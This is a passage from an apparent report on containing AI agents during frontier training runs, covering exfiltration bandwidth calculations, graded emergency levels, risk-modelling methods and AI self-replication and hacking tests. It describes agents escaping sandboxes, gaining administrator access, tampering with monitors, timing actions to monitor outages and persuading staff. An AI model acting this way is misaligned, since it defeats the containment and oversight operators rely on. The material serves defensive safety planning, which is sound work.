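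To bound the worst outcome by what a model cannot do, testers have to try hard to make it succeed. They remove its safeguards, give it strong tools and expert help, and check whether it still fails by a clear margin. Even then, they may miss a skill, and the result covers only the version they tested.

A test that is reassuring for one agent may reveal little about the risk of a training run, because a run can involve many more attempts. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at an escape task, a standard statistical rule puts its true success rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At a 1 percent success rate, a thousand agents trying once each would succeed about ten times in total.

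Developers may present such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with those in older industries and finds the AI cases weaker. Many rest on the developer having found no problems at the point of release. A plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash would not be enough by itself to show that it is safe. The paper also finds that AI safety cases cover the development stage in little detail or leave it out, and that is the stage a training facility has to plan for.

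When a bound rests on the model's circumstances, the evidence for it comes mostly from the facility, including a map of the connections, proof that traffic stops at the set limit, and timed shutdown drills. Engineers can check much of this without understanding the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes several such measures in the US agencies' October practices, including single-use infrastructure and a strict list of approved network destinations behind a monitored gateway.

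These bounds fail when the map is wrong, when someone loosens a rule for convenience, or when an agent persuades a staff member to give it more access. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

If a bound based on the model's capability is wrong, it is wrong for every copy of the model, and there may be no sign of the error until one of them acts. A bound based on the model's circumstances is more likely to fail at a single connection, where a monitor might catch the traffic. A rise in capability can weaken both bounds, because a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in the software that confines it.

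Physical limits are the exception because they hold however capable the model is. A link that carries at most 10 megabits per second, for example, has the same limit for every model. A developer rating a run by its unmitigated worst case could reasonably count physical limits, such as the capacity of a cable or the number of accelerators, and leave out anything that an agent might change through software.

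### An illustrative example: copying one terabyte of weights

Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. The figures here are for illustration and do not describe any particular facility. The time *t* needed to copy *S* bytes over a connection that carries *b* bits per second is

*t = 8S / b*

At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. Detection, decision and shutdown must together take less time than the copy.

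They should take much less time, since a developer would not want to lose half the file either. OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour and to pause the activity within another half hour. In that hour, the faster connection could carry 45 percent of the weights and the slower one less than half a percent.

The planner can also use the response time to set a limit on the connection's speed. If staff need an hour to respond, and no more than 1 percent of the weights may leave in that time, the connection must carry no more than about 22 megabits per second.

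The one-hour estimate assumes that a monitor notices at once. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga cites Anthropic's statement that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In that time, even the 10-megabit connection could carry nearly eight copies of the model. A terabyte of traffic should be far easier to notice than one message, but an agent could make it harder to notice by sending the data slowly. The facility would have to track total outbound traffic over weeks as well as its speed from minute to minute.

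The calculation covers one connection and one kind of harm. Ten connections of 10 megabits per second each would cut the transfer time from 9.3 days to about 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to all routes together. Compression also shortens it. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and engineers can often reduce that to 4 with some loss of quality. The file would shrink to a quarter of its size and take about 33 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, or 2.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

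An employee with a portable drive can take the weights out without using the network, so the developer has to control drives and doors separately. Some harms do not require a copy of the weights. An agent inside the facility can attack an outside company over the network, as happened in July. It could also find a way to run the model on the facility's own hardware without being monitored. The US agencies also single out this kind of unmonitored use for attention.

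### Four site emergency levels

A planner turns bounds into a graded response by deciding in advance which broken assumption moves the site to which level. The table below is a synthesis that no regulator or developer has adopted. Its structure comes from the nuclear emergency classes, and its half-hour limit comes from OpenAI. Several triggers follow the US agencies' practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, those practices call for shutdown policies covering unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. The four barriers in the table are the sandbox, the internal network with its gateway, the controls on stored weights, and the monitoring system.

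| Level | Trigger | Automatic action | Person with authority | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unusual event | An agent tries to get past a barrier and the barrier holds | Pause that agent and save its logs | Safety engineer on shift | 30 minutes to explain the attempt; otherwise level 2 |
| 2. Alert | One barrier fails or nobody can show that it works, or a test reveals a capability that the containment was not built for | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke their credentials | Incident commander on call, who may end the run | 15 minutes to confirm that the agents have stopped; otherwise level 3 |
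| 3. Site emergency | Two barriers fail, an agent tampers with a monitor, or unexplained outbound traffic exceeds 1 percent of the size of the weights | Stop every agent on the cluster that can use tools, close outbound connections and lock the weight storage | Head of security, whom the research team cannot overrule | 15 minutes to confirm the stop and warn companies within the agents' reach; otherwise level 4 |
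| 4. General emergency | Weights or running agents are outside the site, or the stop command does not work | Cut power to the accelerators through a control that agents cannot reach | Chief executive or a named deputy; any site manager may cut the power without waiting | 5 minutes to cut the power; 15 minutes to notify the government and affected companies |

The automatic action takes effect without waiting for the person with authority, who can go further at any time and decides when the site may stand down. This is necessary in the copying example because, at 1 gigabit per second, 1 percent of a one-terabyte model leaves in 80 seconds, which is too fast for a manager to take part. At 10 megabits per second, the same amount takes more than two hours, and a person could reasonably decide. A facility with tighter physical limits can therefore leave more to human judgment.

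Gruetzemacher distinguishes between circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, and escalatory measures, which people authorize step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalation for a system that is working against its operators. Staff will seldom know in the first few minutes which of these they face. It seems safest to stop the agents automatically and restart them only after people have verified that the threat is gone. The table therefore takes its automatic actions from circuit breakers and its standing-down rule from escalatory measures.

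He also argues that a circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected if the breaker itself fails. A network gateway could do this by closing whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the monitors. This would deal with a partial power failure that shuts down the monitors while the agents keep running.

False alarms limit how sensitive the triggers can be. If a monitor raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours of agent activity, a thousand agents running around the clock will trigger between one and two a week on average. At level 1, each false alarm pauses one agent and takes half an hour of an engineer's time. If the same alarm could trigger level 3, it would halt the whole cluster almost every week, and staff would soon look for ways to disable the alarm. Level 3 therefore requires two failed barriers or evidence that is hard to produce by accident.

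Level 4 has drawbacks beyond lost training time. The US agencies want operators to preserve weights, checkpoints and test environments for investigators, and cutting the power destroys whatever is only in memory. If the developer doesn't own the building, it also needs to agree with the owner well before any emergency on who may cut the power and who must authorize it.

### When a bound is no longer credible

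A run can move up a level without any new misbehavior by an agent. Every bound on the worst outcome rests on assumptions, for example that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that the model fails a certain test, or that the monitors are running. If one of these assumptions turns out to be false, the bound no longer holds.

At OpenAI, the failed attempt of May 8 would have been a level 1 event. Once other agents had got out through the package service, the assumption that the sandboxes had no way out was false for every run that used the service, even if its own agents had tried nothing. According to the table, all of those runs would have moved to level 2 as soon as anyone noticed.

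The old analysis may also not cover the run after the developer adds a tool, connects the cluster to another network or starts ten times as many agents. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. The model also changes during training, so each capability test needs an expiry date tied to the progress of the run. If the next test is overdue, the bound lapses and the run should move to a higher response level until someone retests the model.

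Developers also have to set the trigger for a capability below the level at which containment would fail. If a model's success rate on escape tasks could double between tests, the developer should act when it reaches half the dangerous rate.

When it is unclear whether a bound holds, the team should assume it does not. The nuclear emergency classes follow the same principle. An untested bound offers no protection, though a team under deadline pressure will be tempted to treat it as valid until someone disproves it. For the same reason, an alarm that has stopped is a weak reason to lower the response level. The US agencies ask operators to confirm before a restart that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

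### Can anyone bound a model that is still gaining capability?

A skeptic could object that no credible upper bound exists for a model in the middle of training, because its capabilities are rising, the tests lag behind, and nobody can list what a more capable system might think of. Stix and colleagues supply much of the case for this view. They do not believe anyone can say at what level a capability is enough for loss of control, and they expect that future systems may persuade people to grant more access or get around the limits in ways nobody foresees.

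They also argue more generally that once a system has the capability and access to cause loss of control, people are safe only if no serious malfunction occurs, which no developer can guarantee in advance. They call every deployment in such a world "a roll of the dice". If each of a thousand deployments carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

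That result depends on the risk staying constant. If the first deployment carried a 10 percent chance of disaster and each later one carried half the chance of the one before, the total risk would never exceed about 19 percent, however many followed. The argument therefore shows that a safeguard with a small, fixed failure rate is not good enough for an activity that developers repeat indefinitely, but it does not establish that disaster is inevitable.

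In reply to the objection, Gruetzemacher draws on work by RAND researchers to argue that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can build on physical and mathematical constraints that it cannot get around. He also describes a short period just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. A fast shutdown is most valuable then, because the system has not yet spread to places where nobody can find it.

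The reply is convincing for harms that need volume or time, but much weaker for harms that need neither. However intelligent an agent is, it cannot send a terabyte through a 10-megabit connection in an afternoon, and it cannot act without power. But a working exploit for a software flaw may fit in a few kilobytes, and so may a message that persuades an engineer to open a connection. A bandwidth limit low enough to block a short message would also stop the facility's work.

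Tight limits on access also make a model less useful, and training it on practical tasks requires giving it some tools. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen access over time, which would weaken the bounds that depend on restricted access just as the models improve.

A developer that cannot measure a model's capabilities well can still bound part of the outcome. It can train on recorded copies of websites instead of the live internet, run fewer agents at once, and keep the weights behind a connection too slow to carry them out unnoticed. These measures do not bound the damage that a few well-chosen words or lines of code could do. The only firm way to limit that damage is to give the model no way to send text or code to anyone outside. If the training tasks cannot work under that limit and the developer also has no credible bound on the model's capability,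 its leaders have no basis for the risk sign-off that the agencies' practices call for, and the run should not start.

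## Risk models that identify the dominant failure sequences

A bounding analysis estimates how bad an emergency could get, but it does not identify which chain of failures is most likely to cause one. Nuclear engineers rank these chains with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. A few sequences often account for most of the total risk.

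### How probabilistic risk assessment works

An analyst begins with an initiating event, a disturbance that the safeguards must handle. This might be a burst pipe at a power plant or, at a training facility, an agent that leaves its permitted scope. The analyst then draws an event tree, which splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and another where it fails. Each route through the tree is a sequence with its own outcome. Three safeguards give up to eight sequences, most of which end harmlessly.

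A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted result, such as a stop command that has no effect, back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, the stop command has no effect if nobody sends it or if it does not arrive, and it does not arrive if the main network and the backup line are both down.

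The analyst uses the finished tree to list the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the unwanted result. The two here are "nobody sends the command" by itself, and "main network down" together with "backup line down". A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure, and analysts usually look for those first.

The frequency *F* of a sequence is

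*F = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

where *f* is the number of initiating events per year and each *p* is the probability that a safeguard fails, given everything that has already gone wrong. That condition is easy to forget. A backup generator may start 99 times in 100 on an ordinary day and almost never in a flooded basement. If some sequences do more harm than others, the analyst also multiplies each frequency by the expected harm.

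Importance measures show which failures matter most. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure, so a high value marks a failure worth making less likely. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total risk would rise if the failure were certain to happen. A high value marks a safeguard that staff should not switch off for maintenance, even if it rarely fails.

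### The accidents that dominated reactor risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, as the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study, which examined one nuclear plant in Virginia and another in Pennsylvania.

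Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the study found that such breaks contributed little to the chance of a core melt. Smaller leaks contributed more, and so did interruptions of normal operation, such as a loss of outside power, when other equipment or the operators also failed. One sequence at the Virginia plant was rare even among core melts but contributed heavily to the risk of a large release. It began when two valves in a row failed between the high-pressure reactor water and low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. The pipes would burst, and radioactive material would bypass the containment. Regular testing of the valves would greatly reduce the risk, and the NRC later ordered it at plants with the same arrangement.

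The study's absolute numbers held up less well. The 1978 task force on emergency planning zones used its estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years as a check. That same year, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with an interruption of normal operation and a small leak through a stuck valve, which the operators misread. The study had drawn attention to this sort of accident, although a single accident can't validate its ranking.

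### A worked example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent leaves its permitted scope twice a year. Three safeguards are meant to prevent this from causing serious harm. Isolation should keep the agent off outside networks, monitoring should alert staff in time to step in, and an automatic stop should end the run if traffic passes a set limit. These safeguards fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, respectively.

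If the failures are independent, isolation fails 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. Monitoring also fails in a fifth of those cases, so both fail 0.04 times a year. The automatic stop fails in one in twenty of the cases where both fail, so all three fail 0.002 times a year, or once every 500 years.

Now suppose a single cause can disable all three safeguards at once, such as an administrator account that controls the network rules, the monitor and the stop mechanism. If this cause is present in 1% of the cases where an agent leaves its scope, it adds about 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 serious events a year. The total rises to about 0.022 a year, or one event every 45 years, and the shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

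In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some cables. The fire spread through cables that served many systems, which had looked separate when engineers considered them one at a time. The operators of one reactor lost its emergency core cooling.

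The table shows what various improvements would do in the invented example. The added safeguard fails one time in ten.

| Change | All three fail separately, per year | Shared cause, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| Isolation fails half as often | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Add a safeguard that the shared cause also disables | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.0202 |
| Halve the chance of the shared cause | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
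| Agents leave their scope half as often | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Add a safeguard that the shared cause cannot disable | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0022 |

Even halving the isolation system's failures would cut the total risk by less than 5 percent. Adding a mediocre safeguard with its own power supply, login system and staff would cut it by 90 percent, but that safeguard would do almost nothing if it shared an administrator account with the others.

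Isolation, monitoring and the automatic stop each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of only about 9 percent. But switching off the automatic stop would multiply the total risk by 2.7, compared with 1.4 for monitoring. A developer that has to take one of them down for a day of maintenance should therefore choose monitoring.

Common causes of failure are hard to find by testing safeguards one at a time, because each safeguard may pass its own test. At a training facility, these causes could include a shared login system, a bad software update and a manager who can waive every rule. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access in July, which shows that an agent could itself create a common cause of failure.

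### Adapting the method to AI models

Engineers have a list of a reactor's parts and know roughly how often each one fails, but a general-purpose AI model has no equivalent list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a form of PRA that relies less on failure statistics and more on structured judgment, and implements it in a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the work.

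The assessors look for hazards using a taxonomy with four main branches. Three cover the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge (of cybersecurity, for example) and its affordances, such as internet access. The fourth covers the areas of life where harm could occur. For each item, the assessors hold everything else fixed, imagine that item at its highest plausible level, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also consider whether harm could come from the system doing something well or doing it badly. An agent that plans well but misunderstands a safety rule combines both. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence, and ordinary testing for errors is poor at finding those harms. The assessors can then look at pairs of items, since network access and hacking skill together are more dangerous than either alone.

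Risk modelers next turn each hazard into a pathway, a step-by-step route from a property of the system to real-world harm. They can work forward with event trees or backward with fault trees, and each method may reveal steps that the other misses. In one example, an outsider plants a misleading document in a collection that an AI agent consults. The agent retrieves the document during a routine query and sends private data to the wrong person.

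Each pathway gets a severity level from 1 (marginal harm) to 6 (global catastrophe) and a likelihood level from 0 (rarer than 1 in a trillion) to 8 (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1). Where they can, assessors estimate the likelihood of each step separately. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, assessors adjust that figure for how closely the test resembles the real setting, then use it as partial evidence for one step. A table combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the final report card shows the highest risk level in each group.

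To handle uncertainty, assessors record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasoning where they disagree widely, and keep the highest estimate they still find plausible after discussion.

Keeping the highest estimate makes sense when the main worry is overlooking a danger, but it can distort a ranking. A scenario on which the experts disagree will rank above an equally likely one on which they agree. Showing only the maximum also hides the combined risk of many moderate scenarios. The eight likelihood bands cover twelve orders of magnitude, so two sequences whose likelihoods differ by a factor of ten could fall into the same band. The spreadsheet was in its first user tests when the paper appeared, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to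 measure how consistently different assessors would use it.

### Looking for unsafe decisions as well as broken parts

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for finding how such accidents could occur. It treats safety as a control problem. People and machines issue commands, receive feedback and act on their estimate of the system's state, and an accident can follow when that estimate is wrong.

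*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside the company that built it. The agent can read and write company code and use the web, and nobody knows whether it can be trusted. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this setting, so Mylius could compare his analysis with theirs. He analyzed only one threat, the agent sending sensitive code out of the company.

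The analysis has four stages. First, the analyst lists unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed one through the analysis. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with arrows for commands and feedback. Third, the analyst takes each command and asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why each unsafe command might occur.

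Mylius constructed a scenario in which the command to shut the agent down comes late, although no component has failed. Staff detect an attempt to send out code but let the agent finish an urgent project under closer watch. The security team knows the rule but has no authority to enforce it against the heads of research, who underestimate the possible damage. In another scenario, the software orders a protective step and treats it as successful because it receives no feedback. In a third, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve work that the reviewer would otherwise have rejected.

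Mylius acknowledges that the earlier safety case was only a sketch, not meant to be complete, and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His paper therefore shows that STPA can bring organizational causes into an analysis, but not that it does so better than a fault tree built by a good team. To indicate the effort involved, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if corrected early, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. This is Google's own account, and it concerns the reliability of online services.

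Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic developer that uses a coding agent internally. They found detailed descriptions of access controls and monitoring in published safety frameworks and laws, but much less about who sets the rules that those controls enforce. They found no one listed in these documents as responsible for pausing or restricting an agent, or for reporting incidents. They did find someone who could temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit, but no counterpart who could reduce it. Companies may have filled these gaps internally, so the findings concern what outsiders can verify.

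Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less independent, without any single failure. For instance, two reviewers who once checked an agent's code separately might come to rely on the same automated summary. A planner who estimated the chance of a common-cause failure in January may therefore need to raise that estimate by June.

### Recent quantitative models of AI risk

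Researchers have begun to quantify some AI risks, mostly the risk that outsiders will misuse a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure, which Jackson and colleagues summarize. Analysts choose representative scenarios, then use historical data to estimate how often someone starts an attack without AI, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how much a model with given test scores would change each estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for annual damage.

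*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the procedure to cyberattacks. It estimates whether AI increases the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, or the damage done. The estimates draw on two public tests of hacking skill, with judgments from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. AI increased the risk across attack types, in some scenarios by letting attackers work faster and in others by letting less skilled people take part. This matters to defenders because a measure that slows attackers down would do little to keep newcomers out.

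These estimates cover misuse and do not measure how often an agent would escape from a training cluster. They also share the weakness shown in the worked example, the assumption that parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models make this assumption and that it is "rarely justified". Dropping it is laborious because any pair of parameters might be related, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

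Bayesian networks can represent such links. They are diagrams in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it, so an analyst could draw arrows from one administrator account to all three safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use these networks to set risk thresholds, such as one for pausing a deployment. The probability tables grow quickly as the network gets larger, and a standard network cannot represent feedback loops, such as agents adapting to a defense and defenders adapting in response.

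Developers' public safety frameworks contain little of this risk modeling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies. None published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none committed to a process for finding unknown kinds of risk. Meta scored highest on risk modeling, at 41 percent, because it published concrete threat scenarios and the causal paths behind them. The review covered documents, not internal practice, and predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026.

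### The same failure under different methods

In one hypothetical failure, an agent gets out of its sandbox at night and a monitor raises the alarm, but the engineer on duty lets the run continue until morning because a deadline is close. The table compares how an analyst would handle this failure under each method.

| Method | How the failure appears | What the planner gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
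| Event and fault trees | A failed branch, "staff do not stop the run", with a probability from drills or experts | A yearly frequency to set beside those of other sequences | The reason for the delay may never enter the tree |
| PRA for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | One step in a pathway from network access to harm outside the company | A severity level and a likelihood band, with written reasons | Wide bands may not separate this pathway from its neighbors |
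| STPA (Mylius) | A shutdown order that comes too late | Causes to correct, such as the engineer's lack of authority | No estimate of how often it would happen |
| Bayesian network (Jackson and colleagues) | A late stop whose probability rises with deadline pressure | A probability that analysts can update with new evidence | Someone has to estimate every link |

STPA and fault tree analysis work best together. Suppose an STPA exercise finds that the same deadline led the team to loosen the network rules and raise the alarm threshold. Deadline pressure is then a common cause, and the analyst can add it to the fault tree as its own cut set. The tree can show whether deadline pressure matters more than a faulty gateway, which STPA alone cannot show. A planner short of time could start with STPA on the few commands that stop a run, then estimate probabilities only for the scenarios that seem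 plausible.

### Missing data and experts who disagree

Carlucci and colleagues argue that attempts to quantify the risk of loss of control fail at every stage. There is no agreed way to divide the pathways into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply reliable inputs. They also reject fault and event trees for this purpose, because these methods trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear starting event, which a gradual loss of control may lack.

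The argument is persuasive for the most extreme outcomes, but a training facility's safeguards are easier to measure than the behavior of future models. Staff can time their response to an alarm, count the planted test events that a monitor misses, and check how often the network gateway closes when it should. Control incidents since May 2026 also give some evidence of how often agents exceed their scope. This evidence can help a developer decide which safeguard to repair first, although it doesn't give a frequency for human extinction.

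Where data are scarce, analysts combine them with expert judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the Bayesian approach, which starts with an expert's estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. A small number of drills changes the estimate only slowly. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a shared failure at 1 percent, with about as much confidence as 100 drills would justify. After 50 more drills with no shared failure, the estimate falls to about 0.7 percent. If one of those 50 drills had produced a shared failure, the estimate would have risen to about 1.3 percent.

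Expert judgment has its own problems. The same paper warns that people may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, widely reported failure compared with more common but less publicized ones. After the Hugging Face attack, a panel might overestimate the likelihood of another escape through a package service and underestimate that of theft by an employee. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed answers without some data to calibrate on. The systems methods also depend on judgment. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts could draw different control diagrams from the same documents and find different hazards.

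### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of PRA can reply that a planner often needs only the ranking of the sequences, which may stay the same despite large errors in the numbers. In the worked example, the initiating frequency is the most uncertain number, but it multiplies both sequences equally, so the shared cause accounts for nine-tenths of the risk whether agents leave their scope twice a year or two hundred times.

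Experts can also disagree about how likely the shared cause is without changing the ranking. The chance that all three safeguards fail separately is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent, so the shared cause ranks first if its probability is higher than that. Experts whose estimates range from 0.3 to 10 percent, a more than thirtyfold difference, would all tell the developer to deal with it first. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar case for their wide bands, arguing that answering the right question matters more than precision.

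If one expert instead puts the shared cause at 0.01 percent, the experts no longer agree on the ranking. At that estimate, the shared cause accounts for only about 9 percent of the risk, and improving the separate safeguards becomes the better investment. An analyst should therefore rerun the ranking at both ends of the experts' range before anyone uses it to decide how to spend money. If the order changes, drills that test the safeguards together are probably more useful than another round of estimates.

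A ranking also doesn't help with decisions that depend on the absolute level of risk. A developer can use it to choose which weakness to fix first, but not to decide whether the run is safe enough to start after the fix. The dominant sequence could account for the same share of the total risk whether it occurs once in 50 years or twice a year.

Classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes that analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. That is reasonable for pumps and valves after decades of operation, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system may itself discover and exploit new ways of failing. They also say that their method cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns. A PRA therefore ranks and totals the risk from only the sequences that analysts have listed. A planner can still act on the ranking, but should keep some general protection, such as the ability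 to cut the power, that does not depend on correctly guessing how the trouble began.

### A hazard that looks for the weakest barrier

Unlike a failing pump, an agent may choose when and where to act. Suppose a facility has ten network routes and one has been left open by mistake. A malfunctioning program that tries a single route at random will get out about one time in ten, while an agent that tries all ten will get out every time.

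An agent can do as much damage through timing. In the worked example, monitoring fails one time in five. If an agent could tell when the monitor was down and waited for it, monitoring would add no protection, and the frequency of separate failures would rise from 0.002 to 0.01 a year. Under the assumption of independence, failures coincide only by chance, but this agent would make them coincide without breaking anything.

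The case for ranking failure sequences is weakest when an agent can adapt to the fix. If a developer closes an agent's easiest way out, the agent may move on to the next one, whereas fixing the worst valve in a reactor does not make the other valves more likely to fail. The benefit of closing one route can therefore be much smaller than expected from the ranking.

A planner can allow for this by running the model a second time on the assumption that every safeguard an agent can probe or wait out has already failed. In the example, if this applies to isolation and monitoring but not to the automatic stop, serious events from separate failures occur 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 times a year, five times as often as those from the shared cause. The automatic stop, which looked unimportant before, now deserves attention first. Provided that agents can't reach it either, the extra safeguard at the bottom of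 the earlier table cuts the total from 0.022 to 0.0022 serious events a year if failures are accidental, and from 0.12 to 0.012 if the agent is trying to get out.

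## Tests of what models can do and whether they can be stopped

A risk model contains many guesses, and controlled tests can replace some of them with measurements. A capability test has an AI model attempt one step of a failure sequence, such as taking over a network, and measures how often it succeeds. Even a modest success rate matters for planning, because a model gets many attempts during a training run. A safeguard test creates the condition that a monitor or stop command is supposed to handle and checks whether the safeguard works.

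### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of its hacking tests on cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that simulate real systems. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

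No model finished the network attack test until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI had directed the models to attack and given them access to the network, so the test measured ability, not inclination. The network had no active defenders, defensive software, or penalties for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI's post does not mention whether the model's own safeguards were on. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. This result is more informative to planners about the companies an escaped agent might reach than about the training facility.

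OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The same version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

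AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

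AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and internet access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team, human or AI, and that some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

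The head start weakens the result as a test of breaking in from outside, but it matters less for a training facility, where an agent begins inside the network anyway. The missing security team is a bigger limitation, because an emergency plan adds a response team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that noticed the attack early and acted within OpenAI's half-hour targets would have had time to stop even the fastest run, though the test does not show how soon a team would notice.

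### The parts of self-replication

An agent that copied its weights out of a facility would still need a computer to run them on, a way to pay for it, and a way to keep running there. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests these abilities separately. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: getting money and computing power, copying out weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping the copy running.

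AISI tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, or in 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models did well at tasks such as renting cloud computers but poorly at passing identity checks and setting up copies of themselves that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. By that December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of the two best models on its replication tests above 60 percent.

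These tests covered individual steps in simplified settings, and no agent had to complete the whole chain against a defended facility. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model showed harmful behavior spontaneously. The tested models are also older than Mythos Preview and Astra. Planners can conclude that several steps were already within reach in 2025, but they should not assume that the steps those models failed are still barriers today.

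### Leaving the task without being told to

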